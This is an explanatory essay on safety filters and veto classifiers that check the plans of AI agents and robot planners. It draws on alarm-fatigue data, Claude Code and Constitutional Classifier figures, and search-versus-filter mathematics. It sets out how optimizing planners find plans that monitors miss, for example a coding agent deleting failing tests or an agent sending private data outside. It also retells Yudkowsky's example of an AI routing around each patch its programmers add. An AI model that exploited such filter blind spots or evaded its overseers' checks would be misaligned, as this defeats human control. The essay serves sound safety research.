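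Hospital monitors can avoid some false alarms by waiting before they sound. In a Kenyan newborn unit, 87% of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less, according to *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*, so a short delay would have silenced most of them. A veto classifier can't wait to see whether a deletion turns out badly, so it can only examine the plan more closely before the agent acts.

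Programmers who supervise coding agents face a similar stream of requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve nearly all of them, which doesn't prove carelessness, since an attentive reviewer would do the same if nearly all the requests were safe. Anthropic's experiment is stronger evidence of carelessness, because paid testers refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands.

Suppose a filter catches 99% of harmful commands but only asks a person to confirm each one. If that person refuses as rarely as the testers did, the combined system will stop about 13% of harmful commands. That figure is probably too low, because the testers saw an ordinary permission prompt and might have paid more attention to a specific warning, though people will soon stop noticing warnings if 99 out of 100 are false alarms.

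The testers would also have added little as a second check behind Anthropic's classifier. The classifier missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those. Blocking every command that the classifier flagged or the testers refused would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Frequent interruptions also lead people to remove the checks. By June 2026, almost half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without approval. Many of these rules covered every program run with Python or a similar tool, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off altogether. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users at OpenAI likewise allowed every command beginning with "python".

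Evidence from real sessions also favours the classifier. Anthropic had a language model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users mostly chose their own mode, so differences in their work could account for some of the gap.

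### Plans that look the same to the filter

Better training can remove some false alarms, but others are unavoidable because the classifier lacks the information needed to tell a safe plan from a harmful one. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) presents a way to measure how many false alarms a robot's filter must raise for this reason.

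The robot plans with a *world model*, a neural network that predicts the results of an action. An encoder first compresses camera images and other readings into a shorter list of numbers, the *latent*. The planner uses the latent to choose an action, and the filter uses it to check whether the action is safe. Because the encoder learns to keep whatever helps predict the next latent, it may discard details that matter for safety.

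If two situations have the same latent, the filter has to make the same decision about an action in both. When the action is safe in one situation and dangerous in the other, every filter gets one of them wrong. A filter that must almost never accept a dangerous action will reject the action in both situations.

Two recorded situations almost never have exactly the same latent, so the researchers group similar latents and actions into *cells*. They then take a log of past actions, each labelled as safe or as a hazard. The *overlap* is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains at least one hazard. If cell j contains a_j safe actions and b_j hazards, then

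overlap = (total of a_j over cells with b_j ≥ 1) / (total of a_j over all cells).

The theorem applies to filters that make a single decision for each cell. Any such filter that accepts none of the recorded hazards must refuse at least the overlap, meaning the safe actions that share a cell with a recorded hazard. This is because it has to refuse every cell that contains a hazard, including the safe actions there. A filter that refuses only those cells refuses no other safe actions, so it achieves this minimum.

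Suppose cell A contains 600 safe actions and no hazards, cell B contains 300 safe actions and 5 hazards, and cell C contains 100 safe actions and 95 hazards. The overlap is 400 of the 1,000 safe actions, or 40%, and a filter must refuse all of them to catch every hazard. A filter that refuses only cell C refuses 10% of the safe actions but misses 5% of the hazards. Three quarters of the first filter's false alarms therefore come from catching the last 5% of the hazards.

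The same problem affects filters for coding agents. The command "git reset --hard" throws away any unsaved changes, so it can be harmless or destroy a week of a programmer's work. A classifier given only the command can't tell which will happen. Anthropic now gives its classifier the state of the project before such a command, and has it check whether the destination of an upload is public or private. Extra information like this can reduce both misses and false alarms, whereas changing the threshold reduces one but increases the other.

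### The maze experiment

Mootz and colleagues tested three kinds of filter on a simulated ball that a planner steers through a U-shaped maze. They placed a block at random in one of the maze's seven open squares. The block was visible in the camera images but not reflected in the ball's position and speed readings. Each action was a series of five pushes, and the filter checked one action at a time. If it refused the action, the ball braked. An action counted as a hazard if the ball touched a wall or the block during the pushes or while braking after them.

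The filters differed in how their encoders learned:

- The *planner's latent* came from a world model trained without any safety labels.
- The *jointly trained latent* came from the same kind of world model, which also learned to predict the safety labels.
- The *safety latent* came from a separate encoder trained only on the safety labels. The planner kept using the original world model.

The researchers trained the same small classifier on each latent and set its threshold by conformal calibration to miss 2% of hazards. They then tested each classifier on recorded random actions and ran the planner with it. They counted goals only in the 109 of 150 runs where the block didn't cut the ball off from its goal.

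| Measure | Planner's latent | Jointly trained latent | Safety latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| All hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Block hazards accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |
| Runs stopped short of the goal | 61% | 68% | 22% |

All three filters missed about 2% of hazards, as intended, but the filter on the safety latent rejected about half as many safe actions as the others. With that filter, the planner reached as many goals as with no filter. Without a filter, 37% of runs ended with the ball hitting a wall and 11% with it hitting the block. The filter on the safety latent cut these figures to 6% and 1%.

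The other filters allowed even fewer collisions with walls, at 1% or less, but the ball had often stopped moving. Each refusal made the ball brake, and the planner then had to plan again from nearly the same place. It presumably often proposed something similar and was refused again, so retries would have done much less to offset a 30% refusal rate for safe actions than independent ones.

The filter on the planner's latent accepted 15.3% of the hazards that the block caused. It still met its average target because most hazards involved walls, which it could detect from the ball's position. The overall miss rate of 1.8% alone does not show that the filter hardly responded to the block.

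To test this directly, the researchers made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so that the same action was hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. The filter on the planner's latent rejected the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116, so it made exactly one mistake per pair. The filter on the jointly trained latent got both scenes right in 10% of pairs, and the filter on the safety latent did so in 86%.

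Adding safety labels to the world model's training helped surprisingly little, even though the block was visible in the model's images and the labels should have trained it to keep track of the block. Mootz and colleagues trained that model only once, so other training settings might have worked better.

The advantage of the safety latent grew as the researchers made the filters stricter:

| Intended miss rate | Planner's latent: safe actions refused | Jointly trained latent: safe actions refused | Safety latent: safe actions refused |
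|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 5% | 20% | 20% | 11% |
| 2% | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| 1% | 40% | 43% | 21% |
| 0.2% | 67% | 64% | 28% |

At an intended miss rate of 20%, the choice of latent made almost no difference. At 0.2%, the filter on the planner's latent rejected two thirds of safe actions. A designer who wants a very low miss rate should therefore consider what information the classifier receives before adjusting its threshold.

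The overlap is a rougher guide than the theorem might suggest, because it depends on the size of the cells. With half as many latent cells, the overlap of the safety latent rose to 52–54%, and with twice as many it fell to 37%. If every recorded action had its own cell, the overlap would be zero for any latent. The trained classifiers refused far fewer safe actions than the overlap would suggest, because they could distinguish actions within a cell and were allowed some misses. The overlap is useful for comparing latents with the same number of cells, and the safety latent ranked best at all three cell counts.

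Good information doesn't guarantee a good filter either. When the researchers gave the small classifier the exact positions of the ball and the block, it refused 26% of safe actions at the 2% level, more than it did with the safety latent. The separate encoder had apparently put the information into a form that was easier to learn from. All these results come from one maze and one world model.

### What deployed filters refuse and miss

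Anthropic has published detailed figures for its Constitutional Classifiers, which block conversations that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction. They screen a chatbot's conversations instead of an agent's plans, but they face the same trade-off. The prototype described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product. A later version, which covered only chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. This version increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. In automated tests, under 5% of attempts to get forbidden information succeeded, compared with 86% without the classifiers.

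The team first set limits on false alarms. In ordinary conversations of several turns, for example, the system could raise the refusal rate by at most half a percentage point. The team then chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks within these limits. Designers of a low-threshold veto instead fix an acceptable miss rate and tolerate the resulting false alarms. This is one reason commercial filters seldom bother their users but miss more attacks than a strict veto is meant to.

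Some users also faced more false alarms than the low average suggests. The classifiers blocked an extra 3.4% of 1,000 chemistry-related queries from real users, about nine times the increase in general traffic. The false-alarm rate was 26% on the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, compared with 1.5% on an easier set. A research chemist might therefore find such a filter very frustrating.

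Larger classifiers generally raised fewer false alarms on these questions while catching the same share of attacks, which suggests that the smaller ones hadn't learned the chemistry well enough. Sharma and colleagues also found that training on examples generated from a written list of harmless topics helped the classifiers catch many more attacks. Fewer harmless conversations then scored near the threshold, so the team could make it stricter without exceeding its limits on false alarms.

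Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared four versions of the system:

| System | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads requests and answers together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a near-free first stage | 3.5 | 0.050% |

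Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% to the compute needed to run the model. The reduction in compute is a clearer achievement than the drop in refusals. The summary gives that drop as 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% comes from the 2025 paper. Compared with the previous-generation system that Cunningham and colleagues tested, refusals fell by about a third, and the final version refuses slightly more often than the two intermediate versions.

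Even at a refusal rate of 0.05%, most refusals could be mistaken. If one exchange in 100,000 were dangerous and the filter caught every one, dangerous exchanges would make up only 2% of its refusals. Nobody can calculate the true share without knowing the base rate. The published misses come from people who were trying to beat the system and found one serious failure in about 198,000 attempts. Those misses don't show how much dangerous material gets through in ordinary traffic.

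Filters for coding agents have much higher published miss rates. Claude Code's full classifier missed 17% of real overreaching actions and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data elsewhere. OpenAI's reviewer missed 9.7% of artificial cases of overreach and approved 99.1% of the real requests it was tested on. At that rate it would deny six or seven requests out of 720 even if all were acceptable, so the seven denials in OpenAI's sample might all have been false alarms.

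These rates depend heavily on the test. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code tasks that deliberately left the scope or risk of an action unclear. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions it should have blocked and had a false-alarm rate of 19.8%. Both figures are far worse than Anthropic's, which is unsurprising given the ambiguous instructions. They don't contradict Anthropic's results on ordinary work, but a company whose staff write vague instructions should expect rates between the two.

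### Giving each alarm a second look

Developers can reduce false alarms by having a slower, more accurate classifier check whatever a faster one flags. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this idea to a 2001 system by Viola and Jones for finding objects in images, in which a fast first step discarded most of the image so the slower steps had less to examine.

In Anthropic's final chatbot filter, the first stage is a *probe*, a simple formula applied to the chatbot's internal activity as it writes. The researchers estimate that, for some openly available models, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe sent 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system refused fewer than one in 100 of those exchanges. If every flag had led to a refusal, the system would have refused one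 exchange in 18.

Claude Code's two stages use the same language model and receive the same material. The second stage can therefore reuse most of the first stage's processing of the transcript, so it adds fairly little computation.

The weakness of this design is that the second stage can release harmful plans that the first stage caught, but it never sees those that the first stage missed. If m₁ is the first stage's miss rate and r is the share of correctly flagged plans that the second stage releases, the total miss rate is

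m₁ + (1 − m₁)·r.

The total miss rate can never be lower than the first stage's miss rate, m₁. For Claude Code on real overreaching actions, m₁ was 6.6% and the total was 17%, so the second stage released about 11% (r) of the actions that the first stage had rightly flagged. These releases account for more than half of the final misses. The second stage also cleared about 95% of the false alarms. On the artificial attempts to send data elsewhere, misses rose from 1.8% after the first stage to 5.7% after the second.

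Whether the second stage is worth using depends on how often the checked actions are harmful. Suppose that one in 1,000 is. Out of 100,000 actions, the second stage would prevent about 8,100 false alarms and let through about ten more harmful actions, or roughly 780 false alarms avoided for each extra miss. If a false alarm wastes 30 seconds, 780 of them waste six and a half hours. Using the second stage is then better than letting the first stage decide alone only if the average missed action does less damage than losing that much time. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, the break-even point rises to about 65 hours. The miss rates are rough, so the true break-even points could be quite different.

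That calculation ignores users who would turn the filter off. If an 8.5% false-alarm rate leads users to switch off the checks for more than about 11% of their work, and that work is as risky as the rest, the first stage alone will let through more harmful actions than the two stages together. Users seem quite likely to switch off that much, since a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions already started with the checks off when manual approval was the default. Adding the second stage is therefore probably safer for a coding assistant whose filter people can turn off, even though the filter itself then misses more harmful actions. The argument doesn't apply where nobody can bypass the filter and a single miss could be catastrophic.

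Developers can also limit how much the second stage can overrule the first. In Anthropic's chatbot filter, the final score for an escalated exchange weights the probe at 0.55 and the second classifier at 0.45, so a high probe score still raises the final score. Cunningham and colleagues found that the two tend to make different mistakes, and that combining them caught more attacks than either alone.

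Anthropic has added categories of action that Claude Code's classifier should never approve, even if the user asks, such as sending secrets outside the company. This guards against the classifier's usual mistake of concluding that the user had agreed. Users who do want such an action have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

Any guarantee about misses also has to cover both stages. If developers use conformal calibration to give the first stage a miss rate of one in 1,000, and the second stage releases 11% of the harmful plans the first stage flagged, the system will miss about 11% of harmful plans. Developers would need to calibrate on the system's final decision, and a strict enough target would bring back many of the false alarms the second stage was meant to remove.

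## Why can search defeat a filter that rarely errs?

A filter's miss rate is an average over the plans used to measure it. It predicts how often a planner will do harm only if the planner chooses plans in much the same way as those test plans were chosen. A planner that compares many plans and keeps the best one chooses very differently, so it can be almost certain to do harm even though the filter works exactly as measured.

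Suppose that one proposal in 1,000 is harmful and the filter misses one harmful plan in 1,000. About one proposal in a million is then both harmful and accepted. A planner that carries out the first plan to pass the filter runs roughly that risk. (If the filter also blocks a quarter of the acceptable plans, the risk is 1.3 in a million.)

Now let the planner generate ten million proposals, discard the ones the filter blocks, and carry out whichever has the highest goal score. Suppose also that harmful shortcuts score best on the goal. A coding agent that has to get rid of failing tests, for example, could do it fastest by deleting them. The ten million proposals will contain about ten harmful plans that the filter misses, and any of these beats every acceptable plan. With N proposals, a base rate of b and a miss rate of m, the chance that the planner picks a harmful plan is

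1 − (1 − b·m)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−N·b·m).

Here N·b·m is 10, so the chance is 99.995%. Cutting the miss rate tenfold lowers the chance to 63%, and searching ten times as many proposals brings it back to 99.995%.

| Proposals compared | Miss rate 1 in 1,000 | Miss rate 1 in 10,000 | Miss rate 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.00001% | 0.000001% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 1 million | 63% | 9.5% | 1% |
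| 10 million | 99.995% | 63% | 9.5% |
| 100 million | over 99.99% | 99.995% | 63% |

To keep the chance below 1% with ten million proposals, the miss rate would have to be about one in a million. By the rule of three, confirming that would require testing the filter on 3 million harmful plans and having it block them all. The planner can search ten times as much by running ten times as long, but developers need ten times as many harmful plans to support a miss rate ten times lower.

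Ten million proposals would be a lot for a coding agent that takes minutes to write each plan, but a search that uses hints about the filter's weaknesses needs far fewer. Finding a failure of the story filter by deliberate search took less than a thousandth of the effort of finding one by checking random outputs. If a planner's search had a similar advantage, it could find a one-in-a-million miss in about a thousand tries.

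### The same effect in drug screening

Chemists have run into this problem with *docking* programs, which score how well each molecule in a virtual library fits a protein. Chemists then make and test some of the top scorers. *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries* (Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet, 2023) covers what happens as the libraries grow. Some molecules get excellent scores only because they exploit an error in the scoring formula. If 0.001% of molecules do this, a library of a million contains 10 of them and a library of a billion contains 10,000. Chemists who test the top 100 would waste a tenth of their tests with the smaller library and all of them with the larger one.

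This also happened in a real docking screen of 1.3 billion molecules against one receptor. Over 98% of the top 100 were in the wrong chemical form, with hydrogen atoms in the wrong places. Below the top 100,000, such errors almost disappeared. Chemists' usual control tests before a large screen tend to miss these molecules because they are so rare. The type of error also changed from one protein to another. Docking has no separate veto, so this is evidence about selecting on a faulty score in general. But it shows that a one-in-100,000 error can dominate the top of a ranking while barely changing the average.

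### The optimizer's curse

In the ten-million-plan example, the goal score was accurate and only the filter made mistakes. If the goal score is also an estimate, choosing the plan with the highest score makes that score misleading too. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) show that a person who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than its estimate, even when none of the estimates is biased.

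Suppose three options are all worth exactly zero, and the estimate of each one's value has a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is 0.85 on average, so someone who picks that option expects 0.85 on average and gets nothing. The average disappointment is about 2.0 with 30 options and about 5.3 with ten million. Disappointment therefore grows slowly with the number of options when the errors are independent and follow a bell curve.

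Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment, because the option with the highest estimate is then often the best one. The average disappointment is 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart and 0.07 when they are three apart. The original paper gave 0.22 for the first case because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected.

Their remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior expectation. For instance, if true values vary as much as the errors do, each estimate should move halfway towards the average. With the right prior, the adjusted estimate for the chosen option is correct on average, however many options there were.

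A calibrated harm score is already an adjusted estimate of this kind, but it can still be unreliable for the plans a planner chooses. If one in 10,000 of the plans scored at 0.0001 is harmful, choosing plans by harm score alone doesn't change that rate. However, the planner also chooses by goal score. In the example, about one accepted plan in a million is harmful, so a filter that scored them all at 0.000001 would be calibrated, even though nearly all of the accepted plans with the highest goal scores are harmful. To be reliable for those plans, the score would have to be calibrated separately for plans with exceptional goal scores, and random proposals contain very few of those to learn from.

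In the Arbital article *Goodhart's Curse*, Yudkowsky names the general problem after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it. He argues that optimizing a stand-in for what people value "seeks out upward divergence" between the two. The errors are usually worst where training data are scarce. *SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) raises this concern about self-driving cars, because recordings of competent drivers seldom contain risky manoeuvres. A planner that considers such manoeuvres will tend to choose the ones whose value its model overestimates.

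### How far selection can mislead a score

The optimizer's curse is mild when errors are independent. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) proves a limit on the damage for any pattern of errors.

Suppose a planner chooses among N plans. It picks plan i with probability pᵢ, while the reference distribution picks each plan with probability 1/N. The planner is therefore wᵢ = N·pᵢ times as likely to pick plan i as a random draw from the reference distribution would be. The scorer's error on a plan, e, is the plan's score minus its true value.

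The apparent gain from selection is the average score under the planner's probabilities minus the plain average score. The true gain is the same calculation with true values. The difference between the two gains is

apparent gain − true gain = mean(w·e) − mean(e) = mean((w − 1)·e).

The weights average 1, so w − 1 averages zero, and subtracting a constant from every error changes nothing. An error that affects all plans equally is therefore harmless. Write ē for the average error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares, so

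|apparent gain − true gain| ≤ √mean((w − 1)²) × √mean((e − ē)²) = √χ² × σₑ.

Here χ² is the *chi-squared distance* between the planner's choices and the reference distribution, and σₑ is the standard deviation of the scorer's errors across the proposals. If the planner chooses at random among the best k of N plans, √χ² is √(N/k − 1). This is about 16 for the single best of 256 plans and about 3,162 for the single best of ten million.

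A case with four plans shows that the limit can't be lower. Suppose the scorer overrates the first plan by 3 and underrates the others by 1 each, so σₑ is √3. If the planner picks the first plan, the weights are 4, 0, 0 and 0, and √χ² is also √3. The limit is then 3, exactly how much the scorer overrates the chosen plan. More generally, the limit is reached when the scorer overrates each plan in proportion to its extra weight.

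More search can therefore make the guarantee worse. Suppose scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and σₑ is 0.1. The best of 256 plans scores about 2.8 above average, and error could account for 1.6 of that, so the true gain is at least 1.2. The best of 10,000 scores about 3.9 above average, but its error could be as large as 10, so the plan could be much worse than a random one. Bakshi and Bose also prove that if σₑ is at least as large as the spread of the scores, no method of choosing a plan can guarantee any gain.

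These are worst cases, and errors unrelated to the ranking do much less damage. A real scorer falls somewhere in between, depending on its errors on the planner's own proposals, which ordinary tests may not reveal. In one of their robot experiments, a scorer judged 88% of held-out comparisons correctly, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true value of the planner's proposals. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that the plans a planner searches determine which parts of a learned model matter most.

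The same bound applies to a veto if we count a missed plan as an error of 1 and a correct acceptance as 0. If one accepted plan in a million is a miss, σₑ is 0.001. For a planner that chooses at random from the best ten-thousandth of accepted plans, the bound limits the risk of choosing a missed plan to about 10%. Counting gives a tighter limit of 1%, because missed plans can make up at most 1% of those plans. For a planner that chooses from the best millionth, both limits are 100%, because every plan in that group could be a miss.

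### Why the conformal guarantee fails

Conformal calibration guarantees an average miss rate if a new harmful plan is exchangeable with the calibration plans. In the ten-million-plan example, this condition can hold for each proposal, since all are random draws from the same source. The filter still blocks 999 of every 1,000 harmful proposals. But the guarantee doesn't cover the plan the planner carries out, because the planner chose it for passing the filter and beating all the others.

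A planner that learns from the filter's scores also changes which plans it proposes. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) describes the same situation in protein design. Researchers fit a model to their data, an algorithm uses the model to choose new proteins, and experiments then measure the proteins' true properties. The relationship between a protein and its properties stays the same, but the choice of proteins now depends on the model, including its mistakes. *Is novelty predictable?* (2023) points out that a valid confidence range for a designed protein therefore depends on the design algorithm, not just on the model and its data. By the same reasoning, a veto classifier's miss rate depends on the planner and has to be measured again for each new one.

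Developers can sometimes correct for the change by reweighting old data, as Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, explain. They multiply each recorded loss by the ratio

(chance that the new planner takes the action) / (chance that the old planner took it).

The average of the results estimates the new planner's risk before anyone runs it. This works when both planners' probabilities are known and the environment stays the same, but it can't count dangers missing from the data. If the old planner takes a certain shortcut once in 10,000 actions and the new one takes it once in ten, each recorded case should count a thousand times. But there is a 90% chance that 999 recorded actions include no such case.

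Selection also affects the choice between planners. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues warn against estimating the risk of many candidate planners and deploying the most aggressive one that looks safe, because this favours planners whose estimated risk happens to be too low. Their method accounts for this bias and limits how far the new planner can depart from a safe one. An earlier paper, *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024), proves that conformal guarantees can in theory extend to any source of data, but describes the most general version as "exceedingly impractical to compute".

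### The nearest unblocked strategy

Developers who discover a harmful plan that got through can train the filter to block it. In the example, this would leave about nine others, and the planner would pick the best of those. Yudkowsky describes this pattern in Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*. If a planner's top-ranked plan is X and developers add a penalty that excludes it, the next-best plan may be the one most similar to X that avoids the penalty.

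He illustrates this with an AI system whose goal is to make people happy. As it becomes more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin, so its programmers add a penalty for that. It then turns to cocaine, and after they penalize the known drugs, it turns to researching a new one. When they forbid it to administer any such drug, it plans to build a separate machine to do so, then to pay people to do it, and then to advertise heroin. After each correction, the system seems to behave well until it becomes capable enough to find the next option. Eventually it is too capable for the programmers to correct, and it considers altering human brains to produce their own opiates.

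The bad plans keep coming back because whatever made the first one score well on the goal also makes similar plans score well. The system doesn't have to want to get around its programmers for this to happen, and an earlier version of the page on LessWrong describes it as "not secretly an evil genie".

Yudkowsky expects this problem under three conditions. The system must search for whatever best serves its goal. The range of possible plans must be too complicated for anyone to list every plan similar to the blocked one. And the system must lack an exact definition of what people value. Noughts and crosses fails the second condition, because a programmer who bans the centre square can check that none of the other eight is equivalent. Chess is complicated, but it fails the third, because a program can have an exact definition of a win. He concludes that an AI system should choose from conservative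 categories of approved plans rather than from everything not yet banned.

A commenter named Paul agreed with the reasoning but doubted that it described anything people would build. He wrote that a system that maximizes some goal minus a list of patches "looks totally doomed", so sensible developers would work on other designs. Yudkowsky expected advanced systems to maximize something over a rich range of plans, and he suspected that this was where he and Paul really disagreed.

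A planner with a veto is fairly close to the design Paul dismissed, although a modern coding agent has already learned to avoid many bad plans before the filter checks them. A learned filter is also better than a list of patches, because after training on heroin and cocaine it would probably give a new opiate a high harm score too. But it may still accept a plan that has a similar effect but looks quite different, such as the advertising campaign. The more varied the missed plans are, the longer the patching goes on. If all ten in the example used the same trick, the filter might reject them all after one round of retraining.

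### When search doesn't find a miss

The ten-million-plan example assumes that harmful plans occasionally pass the filter and that those that pass outrank every good plan. If either assumption is false, searching more plans adds little danger.

Some harmful plans are so easy to recognise that the filter never misses them. A rule that blocks every command to a certain server has a miss rate of zero for direct commands to it, and zero multiplied by ten million is still zero. For a learned filter, the question is how well its features separate harmful plans from acceptable ones. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, gives a formula for the case where both groups follow bell curves of equal width. If their centres are Δ standard deviations apart, the best possible classifier with a miss rate of m accepts this share of the good plans:

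Φ(Φ⁻¹(m) + Δ),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The formula gives these results:

| Separation (Δ) | Good plans accepted at a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 | At 1 in 10,000 | At 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 0.3% | 0.009% |
| 3 | 46% | 24% | 4% |
| 5 | 97% | 90% | 60% |

Developers can cut the miss rate a thousandfold and still accept most good plans when the separation is 5, but when it is 1, the filter blocks nearly everything. Scrivens, who studies AI systems that modify themselves, calculates that a classifier with a total risk budget of one harmful acceptance over a million steps would accept at most about 87 improvements. A checker that accepts only changes it can prove safe could accept about 500,000.

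The other assumption is about how well the harmful plans score on the goal. If they do no better than good plans, then the winner of ten million is no more likely to be harmful than any other accepted plan, and the risk stays at about one in a million. The intermediate cases are more realistic. Suppose that goal scores follow a bell curve, and that the harmful plans the filter misses score higher than good plans on average. With ten of them among ten million proposals, the chance that a harmful plan wins is roughly as follows:

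| Average advantage of missed harmful plans | Chance that one wins |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0001% |
| 1 standard deviation | 0.01% |
| 2 standard deviations | 0.6% |
| 3 standard deviations | 11% |
| 4 standard deviations | 60% |

A modest advantage isn't enough to make disaster likely, because ten harmful plans have to outscore the best of millions of good ones. A large advantage is most plausible when breaking a rule makes the task much easier, as in deleting failing tests, and least plausible when the safe method is also the most effective.

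Search can also find better plans, even with an imperfect scorer. In *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands*, chemists found more potent drug candidates by screening 2.6 billion molecules than by screening 7 million, although they tested only 34 molecules from the smaller library. In Bakshi and Bose's experiments, harder search improved a robot's performance at opening a window. Bakshi and Bose also prove that, for one common way of weighting plans, slightly harder search raises the average true value exactly when scores and true values are positively correlated among the plans the planner currently favours. This correlation can start positive and become negative as the search moves towards plans the scorer overrates.

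Lowering the threshold helps if harmful plans become rarer at low scores faster than good ones do, as in Scrivens's bell-curve example. With a separation of 3, cutting the miss rate from one in 1,000 to one in a million reduces the share of good plans accepted from 46% to 4%. To end up with the same number of accepted plans, a planner has to generate about 12 times as many proposals, but the accepted plans will include about 86 times fewer harmful ones.

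Lowering the threshold doesn't help with blind spots like the ricin burrito. If the ten missed plans in the example all score near zero, the additional plans it blocks are all good ones. With fewer good plans left, a harmful plan is at least as likely to be chosen as before.

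## What happens when planners search harder against a learned scorer?

Harder search often makes plans worse when a planner relies on a learned scorer, a trained model that judges its plans. In one experiment, it reduced a simulated robot's reward by 76%, though in other cases it helped. Most of the experiments used a scorer that predicts a reward or a cost, and very few published experiments have a planner search against a veto.

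A planner that maximises a predicted reward is drawn towards the plans the scorer overrates most. With a veto, a plan only needs a harm score below the threshold, and the planner gains nothing by lowering that score further. Harmful plans that the veto misses therefore do damage mainly when they also have high goal scores, so experiments with rewards and costs probably overstate how quickly search would defeat a veto.

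### Planning against a learned reward

Bakshi and Bose tested simulated robots that each started with a policy imitating recorded behaviour. At every step, the planner made 256 noisy variations of the policy's next 20 actions, and the scorer rated each one. The planner averaged the variations, weighting each in proportion to e^(score/λ), and carried out the first action of the result. A lower temperature λ gives the top-scoring plans a larger share of the weight. Gentle search used λ = 3 and hard search used λ = 0.01. The planner used the real simulator to predict where each plan would lead, so it couldn't fail by mispredicting the robot's movements.

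The scorers learned from comparisons between pairs of recorded clips. Crowd workers had compared 2,000 pairs for each of two walking robots, a "cheetah" and a one-legged "hopper". For a robot arm that had to open a drawer or slide a plate, a program supplied most of the comparisons, with deliberate errors, and Bakshi and Bose judged some pairs themselves. The table gives the average true return, which is the total reward the robot actually earned:

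| Task and labels | Policy alone | Gentle search | Hard search | Hard search, perfect scorer | Calibrated search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, 2,000 crowd | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 | 357 |
| Hopper, 2,000 crowd | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 | 539 |
| Drawer, 500 synthetic | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 | 840 |
| Drawer, 300 human | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 | 852 |
| Plate-slide, 500 synthetic | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 | 959 |

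Hard search did worse than gentle search in every row. The return fell most, by 76%, on the drawer task with human labels. Hard search opened the drawer in 0 of 20 runs, while the policy alone opened it in 10 of 10. With a perfect scorer, hard search beat the policy alone on every task except the hopper, which often fell over. A 20-step plan is too short to reveal that danger, so the learned scorer doesn't explain all of the hopper's losses.

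The usual test, agreement with labels held out from training, did not reveal the problem. The scorers' agreement ranged from 75% to 97% and was highest for the one trained on human labels for the drawer.

Ties seem to explain why such accurate labels failed. The person matched the true ranking on 97.6% of the pairs they decided, but they called 55 of the 300 pairs ties. When the researchers instead labeled all 300 pairs by true return, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. It did equally well after they dropped 55 random pairs, but it never opened the drawer after they dropped the 55 ties. A planner mostly chooses between similar plans, so it needed the comparisons that the person couldn't make. In one recorded run, the arm pulled at the air in front of the handle.

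More labels made hard search safe on the drawer task but not on plate-slide. With 2,000 synthetic labels, hard search on the drawer scored 948, compared with 899 for gentle search. On plate-slide, hard search still cut the return from 977 to 319, a larger drop than with 500 labels. On the window-opening task, search raised the return from 295 to between 375 and 392, regardless of the number of labels.

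### Limiting the search

Bakshi and Bose's safest repair limits the search according to how well the scorer ranks the planner's own proposals. Someone first ranks 100 pairs of these proposals. If c is the share of pairs that the scorer puts in the same order, the estimated correlation between scores and true returns is

ρ = sin(π(c − ½)).

When ρ is positive, the estimated size of the scorer's errors is

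σ = (standard deviation of the scores) × √(1 − ρ²).

If the scorer orders 90 of the 100 pairs correctly, ρ is 0.95 and σ is 31% of the standard deviation of the scores. If it orders 75 correctly, σ rises to 71%. With 50 or fewer, the scorer is no better than guessing, and the planner doesn't search.

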